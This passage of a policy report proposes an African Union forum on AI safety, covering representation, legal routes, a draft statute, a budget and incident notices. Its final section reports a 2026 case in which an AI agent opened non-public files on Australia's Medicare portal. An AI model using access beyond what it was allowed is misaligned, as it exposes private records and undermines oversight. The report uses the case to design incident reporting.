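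Countries that joined later would inherit rules they had no part in writing. The founders could limit their advantage by making the rules expire after two years, when every member would have to approve new ones.

The survey evidence best supports full membership with shared technical work. Every state would have a seat and a vote, but only those with the staff would test systems or investigate complicated incidents. Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria might test a medical chatbot in Swahili, Arabic and Hausa, then give the results to all 55 members. Countries without testers would get useful findings without delaying the countries that have them.

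As with joint testing in ASEAN, the states that run the tests would gain influence, so all members should approve the list of systems to test and receive the full results. The forum would also have to pay the testers' costs, because a government might not keep lending its best engineers to its neighbours for free.

ASEAN could use the same design at a lower cost because it has only eleven members. Singapore could do much of the early testing, and Malaysia could join once its new institute has staff.

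### Who speaks for a state

Several officials or agencies could represent Kenya. Its Special Envoy for Technology, Philip Thigo, attended the launch of the international network of AI safety institutes, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. When researchers presented a report on AI's capabilities and risks in Kenya, an official from the ICT Security Directorate represented the government, according to The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*. The communications regulator or the data protection authority could also take the role.

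Governments would probably choose members according to what they want from AI. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Toward AI Governance Alignment in Africa, Middle East, and Türkiye (AMET) Region* (2026) divides national strategies into four types, centred on state security, innovation, rights or development. A government whose strategy centres on state security might send an intelligence officer, while its neighbour might send an official whose job is to attract investors. The two might struggle to agree on an agenda.

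A digital ministry is usually the best choice for the main seat because it can speak for the government and already deals with other departments. It may also be responsible for promoting the AI industry, so it should not be the only channel for reporting problems. A data protection authority can be more independent and often hears complaints directly from the public, but it may have no responsibility for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice without misusing anyone's data.

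Security services know about hostile uses of AI that other officials never see. However, their presence could discourage people from reporting government misuse of AI, and the Global Index found credible evidence of such misuse in 35 of 135 countries. Security officials should join for particular subjects, such as attacks on power grids, and a civilian should hold the permanent seat. A research institute can explain a test result better than a government body can, but it cannot commit the government to act on it, so its staff would be most useful as advisers.

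Many countries would not have to create a new office. Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime, far more than the 11 with recorded AI safety activity. The bodies that enforce these laws could supply the first technical contacts, and the digital ministry could hold the country's seat on the forum.

### Companies, universities, civil society and funders

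Companies have information that governments need, including how often their systems fail and where people use them. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), published after meetings in several countries, reported broad agreement that evaluators need more data on real-world use. A forum should be able to call companies to give evidence, but companies should not have a vote or attend when governments discuss whether to act against a product.

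Civil society groups need a more secure place in a regional forum because only 27% of the countries in the Global Index have a working way for them to take part in AI governance. The forum could give them a right to submit incident reports and receive written answers, even if their own governments refuse to listen. In Africa, such groups mostly raise awareness and build skills, and fewer monitor governments, so some would need money and training to do this well.

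Universities can supply independent testers, but their independence is harder to protect when research money is scarce. Excluding every researcher with company funding could leave a Kenyan panel short of people. It would be more practical to publish each expert's funding and keep them out of decisions on any company that has paid them or their institution in the past three years.

Funders, researchers and regulators can be closely connected. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists Google as a partner in training African data protection authorities, which may have to investigate Google. Meta was a partner in the Center's study of AI governance in Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye. Canadian and British public bodies fund the index. None of this proves that anyone changed a finding, and some of the work might not exist without such money. But a forum that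 used the research would need to tell its members who paid for it.

Funders should have no seat on the body that sets the agenda or hires staff. A forum could pool donations in a common fund and cap any one donor's share at, say, 20%. The cap should apply to foreign governments as well as companies. The fund could cover travel for civil society groups, so that they would not have to ask a technology company to pay.

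### Representation in the network of institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from its name after talks in San Diego, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom took over as coordinator, according to the UK government. The AI Security Institute (2026), Britain's testing body, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is still the only member from Africa, and Singapore the only one from ASEAN.

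The network has begun to agree on how to test AI. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, from the American standards agency NIST, announced a list of good practices and open questions for automated evaluation. Countries outside the network can read the list but had no part in agreeing on it.

The European Union's membership in the network is a useful precedent because France, one of its member states, is also a member. The African Union could in principle hold a seat alongside Kenya, and ASEAN could hold one alongside Singapore. Kenya joined without a dedicated safety institute, so the network does not seem to require one.

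A regional representative could bring test results in languages that the ten members do not cover and pass new methods on to every focal point in the region. Kenya can do some of this already, but it has no mandate to speak for the other 54 states and may not want to pay for the work. The current members might object to sharing confidential findings about a company's model with dozens of governments. Observer status would probably be easier to obtain, and full membership could follow if the forum showed that it could protect such information.

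### Representation at the United Nations

The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, is open to all its member states, so African and Southeast Asian governments can attend without a regional seat, but they need something specific to present. At the session on safety, South Africa called for frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister argued that when a few places hold most AI infrastructure, they also produce most of the evidence about AI's risks. A regional forum could address that complaint by producing its own evidence.

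The second Dialogue is due in May 2027. Before the first, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against filling the two days with scripted national statements and recommended using the months between meetings to prepare more structured contributions. Orembo expects the Dialogue's secretariat to rely on outside groups for this background work. A ten-page regional paper with test results and incident figures could therefore have more influence than dozens of separate speeches.

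The 40 experts on the UN's scientific panel come from every region but serve in a personal capacity, according to allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* (2026), so a regional forum could not send a delegate to represent its members. The forum could still give the panel evidence. The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July, warned that AI systems are least predictable where data and other resources are scarce, and hospitals and regulators in those places could help test that claim.

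A UN-supported network for developing AI skills began work in Geneva on 5 July 2026, and the Kenyan university JKUAT was one of its founders (JKUAT, 2026). A regional forum could also ask JKUAT to reserve training places for officials from countries that have no AI specialists. Those officials could later join the forum's testing teams.

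## Legal routes to a permanent mandate, and a draft for the African Union

The African Union has at least five legal ways to create a forum on AI safety. The best one for a permanent body is a decision by the Assembly of heads of state to adopt a statute, because it covers all 55 members without needing approval from national parliaments. The Commission could meanwhile start a smaller version within months under its own terms of reference.

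### Five ways to found the forum

Most of the routes depend on the African Union's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act. Articles 5(2) and 9(1)(d) allow the Assembly to establish new organs. Article 7 requires consensus or, failing that, the votes of two-thirds of all member states, which is 37 of 55. Nineteen governments could therefore block a forum by voting against it or abstaining. The times below are rough estimates based on past cases.

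| Route | Legal basis | Who decides, and by what majority | Likely time | Funding | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Constitutive Act, Article 5(2) | Assembly, by consensus or two-thirds of members; then each state ratifies | Two to ten years | Secure if the treaty sets contributions | Only by a further agreement between its parties |
| Assembly decision adopting a statute | Constitutive Act, Articles 5(2) and 9(1)(d) | Assembly, by consensus or two-thirds of members | One to three years | Fairly secure with a line in the Union's budget | Another Assembly decision |
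| Subsidiary body of the Peace and Security Council | The Council's protocol, Article 8(5) | The Council's 15 members, by consensus or two-thirds of those voting | Weeks to create, possibly years to start work | Weak, with no budget of its own | A Council decision, or neglect |
| Sub-committee of a ministerial committee | Constitutive Act, Articles 14 to 16, and the committee's own rules | Ministers, under those rules; the Executive Council approves changes to them by consensus or two-thirds | One to three years | Depends on a Commission department | A decision by the ministers |
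| Terms of reference from the Commission | Constitutive Act, Article 20 | Commission, without a vote of member states | Under a year | Weak, from departmental money and donors | A decision by the Commission |

A treaty would give the forum the firmest legal basis. It would bind the states that ratified it, and a later summit could not remove their duties by an ordinary decision. Ratification can be fairly quick when governments want a new institution. The African Union's *Protocol relating to the Establishment of the Peace and Security Council* (2002) came into force in December 2003, less than 18 months after leaders adopted it.

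A statute can contain most of the same rules, but the Assembly adopts it directly, as it did for Africa CDC. Article 9 makes the Assembly responsible for ensuring that members comply with the Union's decisions. But an Assembly decision does not by itself change national law, so a government that needed new powers to collect incident reports would still have to ask its parliament for them.

Under its rules, the African Union's Peace and Security Council could act fastest. Its protocol allows it to create any subsidiary body it needs for its work. If the Council cannot reach consensus, ten votes are enough when all 15 members vote. In Article 7(3) of the protocol, member states agreed to accept and implement the Council's decisions, so a duty to report incidents would have a stronger legal basis in a Council decision than in a Commission document. But most AI failures in hospitals and banks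 fall outside the Council's remit.

The Council's existing committees also show that a committee can be created and then do little. *PSC subcommittees*, by the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), found that only two of the five were active in mid-2025. The sanctions committee was created in 2009 but did not meet until June 2024. The counter-terrorism committee, created in 2010, still had no terms of reference in mid-2025. The Council can abolish four of the five committees, but one of the two active ones, which brings together military officers, is established by the protocol and can be abolished only by a treaty amendment.

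ISS sees this flexibility as a strength, and suggests that AI may require a new temporary committee. Such a committee could be useful for investigating a single problem, such as cloned voices in election campaigns. But a permanent forum needs more protection in case the Council's 15 member governments lose interest.

Ministers could host the forum as a sub-committee of one of the Union's Specialised Technical Committees. Only the Assembly can create a new committee of this kind, so the sub-committee would have to fit within an existing committee's rules, which the Executive Council approves. The committee for communication and information technology is the obvious choice because its tasks already include developing common African digital strategies, according to Cyber Policy Portal's *Specialized Technical Committee on Communication and ICT (STC CICT)*. Digital ministers would understand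 the subject, but health and finance ministers might ignore their colleagues' sub-committee.

Finally, the Commission can write terms of reference for a group that falls within its existing work, as it did for the Advisory Group on AI. The Commission is the Union's secretariat under Article 20, and the Assembly determines its functions. It can invite governments to name focal points and share information about incidents, but it cannot require them to do either.

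The Union could combine two of these routes. The Commission could run a two-year pilot, with focal points and voluntary incident notices, while governments negotiated the statute. The pilot would give them some evidence on how many notices to expect and how much staff time each one takes. But governments might treat the pilot as good enough and never adopt the statute. To reduce this risk, the pilot's terms of reference should end on the date of a particular summit, so that the heads of state have to either adopt the statute or let the forum close.

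### What ratification cost the Malabo Convention

The African Union's Assembly adopted its treaty on cyber security and personal data protection in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, on 27 June 2014. The treaty, known as the Malabo Convention, came into force almost nine years later, on 8 June 2023. According to EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's Cybersecurity Treaty Enters into Force*, this was 30 days after Mauritania deposited the 15th ratification. Mauritania had signed the treaty in February 2015.

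Negotiating the text had already taken several years. Diplo's *The Malabo Convention* (2024), a presentation by a foundation that trains diplomats, traces the process to a ministerial declaration in 2009. The first draft appeared in 2011, and the ministers responsible for information technology endorsed a draft in 2012. Consultations and an online petition against the convention followed. Justice ministers approved the legal text in 2014, and the Assembly adopted it that year. The convention entered into force 14 years after the 2009 declaration.

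Even then, it applied to only a minority of the Union's members. A status list from the African Union (2024) shows 16 ratifications in July 2024. Another 13 states had signed without ratifying, and 26 had done neither, including Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya and Morocco. The Peace and Security Council had appealed for ratification the month before, in the same communiqué that requested the Advisory Group. By 2026 only 20 states had ratified, according to Mondaq's *Cybercrime Threats To Africa In 2026*.

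The convention's design was part of the problem. The Chatham House comment *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) blames the decision to put electronic transactions, data protection and cybersecurity in one treaty. African countries had usually passed separate laws on these subjects, with different definitions of cybercrime and standards of evidence. EU Cyber Direct adds that the drafters barely consulted companies and civil society groups, and even sought to abolish gambling as a cybersecurity measure. A government that supported nearly all of the convention could still have had trouble getting it through parliament.

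African governments have shown interest in cybercrime. Algeria chaired the committee that drafted the United Nations convention against it, and 21 African countries signed that convention within a week of its opening in October 2025. A shorter African treaty might therefore have done better than the Malabo Convention. But newer treaties have also stalled. By November 2026 no state had ratified the African protocol on the right to a nationality, according to *ACHPR89* (2026), an update from the human rights organisation ISHR.

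A treaty that took 12 years from first draft to entry into force would be a poor place for detailed rules on AI. A treaty finished in 2014, for example, would have been written before modern chatbots existed. Chatham House recommends that the Union help governments apply the UN convention through model laws, shared definitions, guidance notes and peer review. The same tools would suit an AI forum because it could revise them every year.

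The case for a treaty is stronger where officials need legal powers across borders, for example to obtain evidence from a bank in another country. allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026), an analysis by Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu for African Arguments, accepts that investigators need such powers but argues that treaties alone do not make institutions respond quickly. In 2025, Interpol coordinated a police operation by 18 African countries and the United Kingdom that led to 1,209 arrests and recovered $97.4 million. It succeeded through shared aims and established channels, when most of the Union's members had not ratified Malabo. An AI forum could build such channels first and ask for a treaty if it found a specific problem that only a treaty could solve.

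### From a Commission draft to the Assembly

An Assembly decision does not need ratification, but the proposal still has to pass through most of the Union's levels of decision-making. Suppose the Commission starts work on a statute in January 2027 and everything goes well.

1. From January to March, the infrastructure and energy department writes a draft with the Commission's lawyers and estimates its cost.
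2. From April to October, member states comment on the draft, and their experts meet to validate it, which means agreeing that it is ready for political approval.
3. In November, the ministers for communication and information technology consider the draft and recommend it to the Executive Council.
4. Before the end of the year, justice ministers check that it fits the Constitutive Act and does not conflict with the mandates of existing bodies.
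5. In January 2028, the ambassadors' budget sub-committee examines the cost. The full ambassadors' committee then settles remaining disputes and prepares a draft decision.
6. In February, the Executive Council of foreign ministers approves the text and sends it to the Assembly, which adopts it a few days later.

This would take 13 months, and a single missed meeting could add a year or more. The least predictable step is the session of the technology ministers. The African Union's *STC on Communication and Information Communications Technology* lists ordinary sessions in October 2019, October 2021 and November 2023. If the ministers keep to this pattern, their next ordinary session after 2027 will be in 2029, although the Union's ministerial committees can also hold extraordinary sessions.

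Legal review can be quick once a text reaches the agenda. Justice ministers examined several committees' rules of procedure in November 2017, and the African Union's Executive Council approved them the following January in its *Decision on the Draft Rules of Procedure of Specialized Technical Committees*. But when the agenda is crowded, ministers may not reach every text. At an earlier extraordinary session, they cleared 20 legal texts but did not reach two others, one of them a protocol on abolishing the death penalty, according to an African Union report. A short statute with few disputed clauses has a better chance of getting through.

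Consultation may take much longer than seven months. Africa CDC began consulting governments on a framework for health data in 2025, and member states validated it in October 2026. It still has to go through the Union's policy organs, which are expected to consider it in 2027, according to Pan-African News Wire's *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026). An AI forum would affect more ministries than health data does, so two or three years is a more realistic estimate than 13 months.

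The final step can also take time. The Executive Council provisionally adopted a revised statute for the Commission in October 2020 and left final adoption to the Assembly, according to the African Union's *Decision on the Draft Rules of Procedures of the Assembly*. The Assembly could shorten this stage under Article 9(2), which lets it delegate any of its powers. It could approve the forum in principle at one summit and authorise the Executive Council, which meets at least twice a year, to adopt the statute. Africa CDC's revised statute went through a similar process in 2022.

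The Assembly has made new technologies for continental integration part of the African Union's theme for 2027, as the Union's Peace and Security Council noted in April 2026. The theme gives ministers a reason to put the proposal on their agendas that year, though it does not create a budget or a mandate.

### An illustrative mandate

The following draft is this report's own example and has no official status. It paraphrases the clauses of a short statute that the Assembly could adopt by decision.

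**1. Purpose and scope.** The forum helps member states prevent and reduce harm from AI systems, including harm from malfunction, misuse and attacks on the systems. It shares information, coordinates positions and proposes compatible rules. It does not regulate companies or oversee military operations.

The two exclusions should make the statute easier to adopt, because they leave regulation to national authorities and military AI to the Peace and Security Council. Founders could instead begin with AI in public services, such as hospitals and welfare offices. That would give the staff a smaller task but leave out fraud, which is probably the problem that most needs a cross-border response.

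**2. Members.** Every African Union state has one seat. Within 60 days, each government names an official who can speak for it and a deputy who can receive urgent messages. States with testing staff may do technical work for all members.

The draft's provisions on seats and shared testing follow the membership design that best fits the capacity surveys. The alternative, admitting only states that accept the reporting duties, would make membership more meaningful but leave gaps in the warning system. The draft includes a deputy because an incident notice sent to one person may go unread for a fortnight while that person is on leave.

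**3. Chair.** Members elect a chair from a different African region every two years. The vice-chair comes from the region that will take over next.

The chair of the Peace and Security Council rotates every month among its members, in alphabetical order. That may suit a body that meets at least twice a month, but a monthly chair of this forum would usually leave office before the annual meeting. A commissioner would provide more continuity as chair, but would then be supervising the forum's staff on behalf of the governments while also employing them.

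**4. Secretariat.** Six staff in the Commission's infrastructure and energy department serve the forum. They share information with the Advisory Group's secretariat. The Commission may not move them to other work without the forum's consent, and only the Assembly may abolish their posts.

This keeps a larger department from absorbing a small team. It also limits the Commission's ability to respond to an emergency elsewhere, so its managers may object. A member state could host the secretariat instead, as Malaysia plans to do for ASEAN. That would cost the Union less but make the secretariat more dependent on one government.

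**5. Annual meeting and technical groups.** The forum meets in Addis Ababa every October and online once a quarter. It has technical groups on health, on finance and public services, and on security. Each group closes after two years unless members renew it.

Meeting in October gives members four months to prepare decisions for the February summit. The expiry rule should prevent the forum from accumulating inactive groups, as the Peace and Security Council has. Members could meet in person twice a year if the quarterly calls proved too superficial, but small ministries would lose more working time.

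**6. Reporting dates.** Each state sends a report of no more than five pages by 31 July. The secretariat publishes the forum's annual report by 30 November, with a section that independent experts write and sign. The Executive Council answers each recommendation within four months and gives reasons for any it rejects.

The four-month limit is modelled on the European AI Office's, and foreign ministers could meet it at their February session. States could instead report every two years, in time for the technology ministers' session. A two-year schedule would suit small administrations but would let a government hide a poor record for longer.

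**7. Incident notices.** A government notifies the secretariat within 72 hours of learning about a serious AI incident on its territory or in its systems. Serious incidents include any that cause death, grave injury, major financial loss or disruption of an essential service, and any in which an AI system gains unauthorised access to non-public government or health records. The notice may be incomplete. The secretariat warns the other focal points within 24 hours, and the government sends a fuller account within 30 days.

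Speed matters more than completeness at this stage, because other countries can start checking their systems before anyone knows the cause. Alternatively, notices could be voluntary for two years and compulsory from the third, unless members vote to postpone the change. More governments would probably accept that version, but the secretariat would get fewer warnings while it was trying to show that the system works.

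**8. Model policies.** The forum prepares up to two model policies a year. The first two cover public contracts for AI systems and incident reporting by companies. Each government reports within 12 months whether it has adopted, changed or rejected each policy.

Model texts let countries move at different speeds while bringing their laws closer together, and the 12-month report makes inaction visible. The contracts text could usefully include a right for regulators to inspect the system. The African Union Peace and Security Council has already supported policies that promote disclosure of source code. The alternative to model texts is a binding protocol on one subject, which would suit a duty that only works if every country has the same rule.

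**9. Funding.** The Union's regular budget pays for the staff, the annual meeting, interpretation and the incident register. Donors may pay for other work through a common fund, but no donor may provide more than 20% of the fund. Donors have no seat and no role in hiring.

The forum could then keep meeting and sending warnings even if every donor left. Founders might prefer to start with donor money and move the costs to the regular budget over five years. That would make the first budget easier to approve, but ambassadors would have to agree to a larger bill every year. The African AI fund that the Peace and Security Council wants would be a poor substitute, since it is meant to finance infrastructure and start-up companies.

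**10. Confidentiality.** The government that sends a notice decides whether the public, all members or only certain officials may see it. Restrictions end after 12 months unless the government renews them and gives reasons. The secretariat may always warn members about a danger without naming the country affected, and it publishes yearly totals.

Few governments would report a breach of their health records if the report became public the next day. But permanent secrecy would let them use the forum to hide embarrassing failures. The forum could instead publish each report automatically after 90 days, with personal and security details removed. This would be better for researchers and patients than permanent secrecy, but governments would probably file fewer reports.

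**11. Review.** In the fifth year, reviewers from outside the Commission assess how many notices led to action, how many states met their deadlines and what the forum cost. The Assembly considers their findings at its next summit. The forum continues unless the Assembly decides to close it.

A forum that continues by default cannot lapse just because ambassadors ran out of time to discuss its renewal. A mandate that expired after ten years would put more pressure on staff to produce results, but it would also give opponents an easy way to end the forum without arguing against it.

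### A budget of about $1.3 million

Under the assumptions below, the forum would cost roughly $1.3 million a year. These assumptions are round planning figures, which the Commission would have to replace with the Union's own pay scale, travel allowances and interpreters' rates before ambassadors examined the budget.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people at $90,000 each, including allowances | $540,000 |
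| Travel to the annual meeting | 55 delegates at $3,000 each | $165,000 |
| Interpretation and translation | One annual meeting, quarterly calls and the main reports | $100,000 |
| Incident register | Secure messages, maintenance and practice warnings | $60,000 |
| Technical groups | Three groups of 15 people, each with one trip at $3,000 | $135,000 |
| Joint tests | Three widely used products at $50,000 each | $150,000 |
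| Civil society travel | Ten people at $3,000 each | $30,000 |
| Reserve | 10% of the items above | $118,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,298,000** |

The total depends most on staff pay, and would rise to about $1.5 million if each post cost a third more. Most of the money for joint tests would also pay for people, since Ireri and colleagues estimate that the equipment for testing a mid-size model costs less than $10,000. Testing the largest models would require a much bigger budget or access to another institution's computers.

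Under the draft mandate, the regular budget would have to cover $865,000 of the total. Divided equally, that would be about $15,700 for each member state, although the Union could use its normal scale of contributions. Most governments could afford this, but members were paying only 24% of the Union's programme budget in early 2026. If they paid the same share of the forum's costs, they would provide about $312,000, which would not cover the salaries. The founding decision should therefore create the staff posts and name the budget line that will fund them.

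### What the notice duty would do in the Medicare portal case

An incident in Australia in 2026 is a good test of the draft's incident clause. In June, an AI agent from OpenAI opened non-public files on the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The warning came at least ten weeks after the access and at least ten days after OpenAI learned of it.

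Suppose the portal had belonged to Ghana's health insurance scheme, and the forum had already been operating. Opening non-public files might not have injured anyone or interrupted a service, so a definition limited to visible harm could have allowed Ghana not to report the incident. The draft therefore covers unauthorised access. Ghana would have had to notify the secretariat by 13 September, and the other 54 governments would have been warned by the following day.

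Their officials could then have searched their own portals' access logs from June for similar activity. A government that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had nothing to check. The forum's model policy on public contracts should therefore require suppliers to keep access logs for at least a year.

The governments could also have sent their questions to OpenAI jointly. Ghana alone might have waited weeks to learn what the agent had opened and whether it had copied anything. A joint request would have been harder to put off, and OpenAI would have had to prepare only one reply. But the forum could not have compelled the company to answer.

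The notice duty would not have shortened the delay before 10 September. It binds governments, and its 72 hours start when a government learns of the incident. In August only the company knew, and an African Union statute cannot impose duties on a company in California. If Ghana had monitored its own portal, it could have learned of the incident earlier, and its duty to warn the others might have begun in June.

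African governments have three ways to reach the company itself. National laws could require companies that offer AI services in a country to report unauthorised access to that country's public systems. The forum's model policy would help governments write similar rules, but a country would have trouble enforcing its law against a company with no office or assets there.

Public contracts could be quicker. A government that buys AI services could require the supplier to report any incident involving its public systems within 72 hours of discovering it, even if the incident involved a different product. In this case the warning would have arrived in August or, at the latest, the first days of September. But a contract binds only companies that sell to the government.

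The secretariat could also ask the largest AI companies to promise to notify it of incidents directly. Such a promise is easy to obtain and could cover countries that have neither an AI law nor a contract. It would be least reliable when an incident was embarrassing enough for a company to want to delay reporting it. The forum could publish the dates on which each company discovered and reported an incident, so that governments could consider the company's record when choosing suppliers.

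Officials would still need to be able to act on a fast warning. In an Interpol survey of 36 African countries, 94% of the responding law-enforcement agencies lacked adequate tools for examining digital evidence, and 89% named cross-border cooperation as the main obstacle to successful investigations, according to Mondaq. The notice duty could make cooperation easier, because officials in every country would know whom to call. To help agencies without adequate tools, the forum would have to lend them an expert from one of its technical groups.
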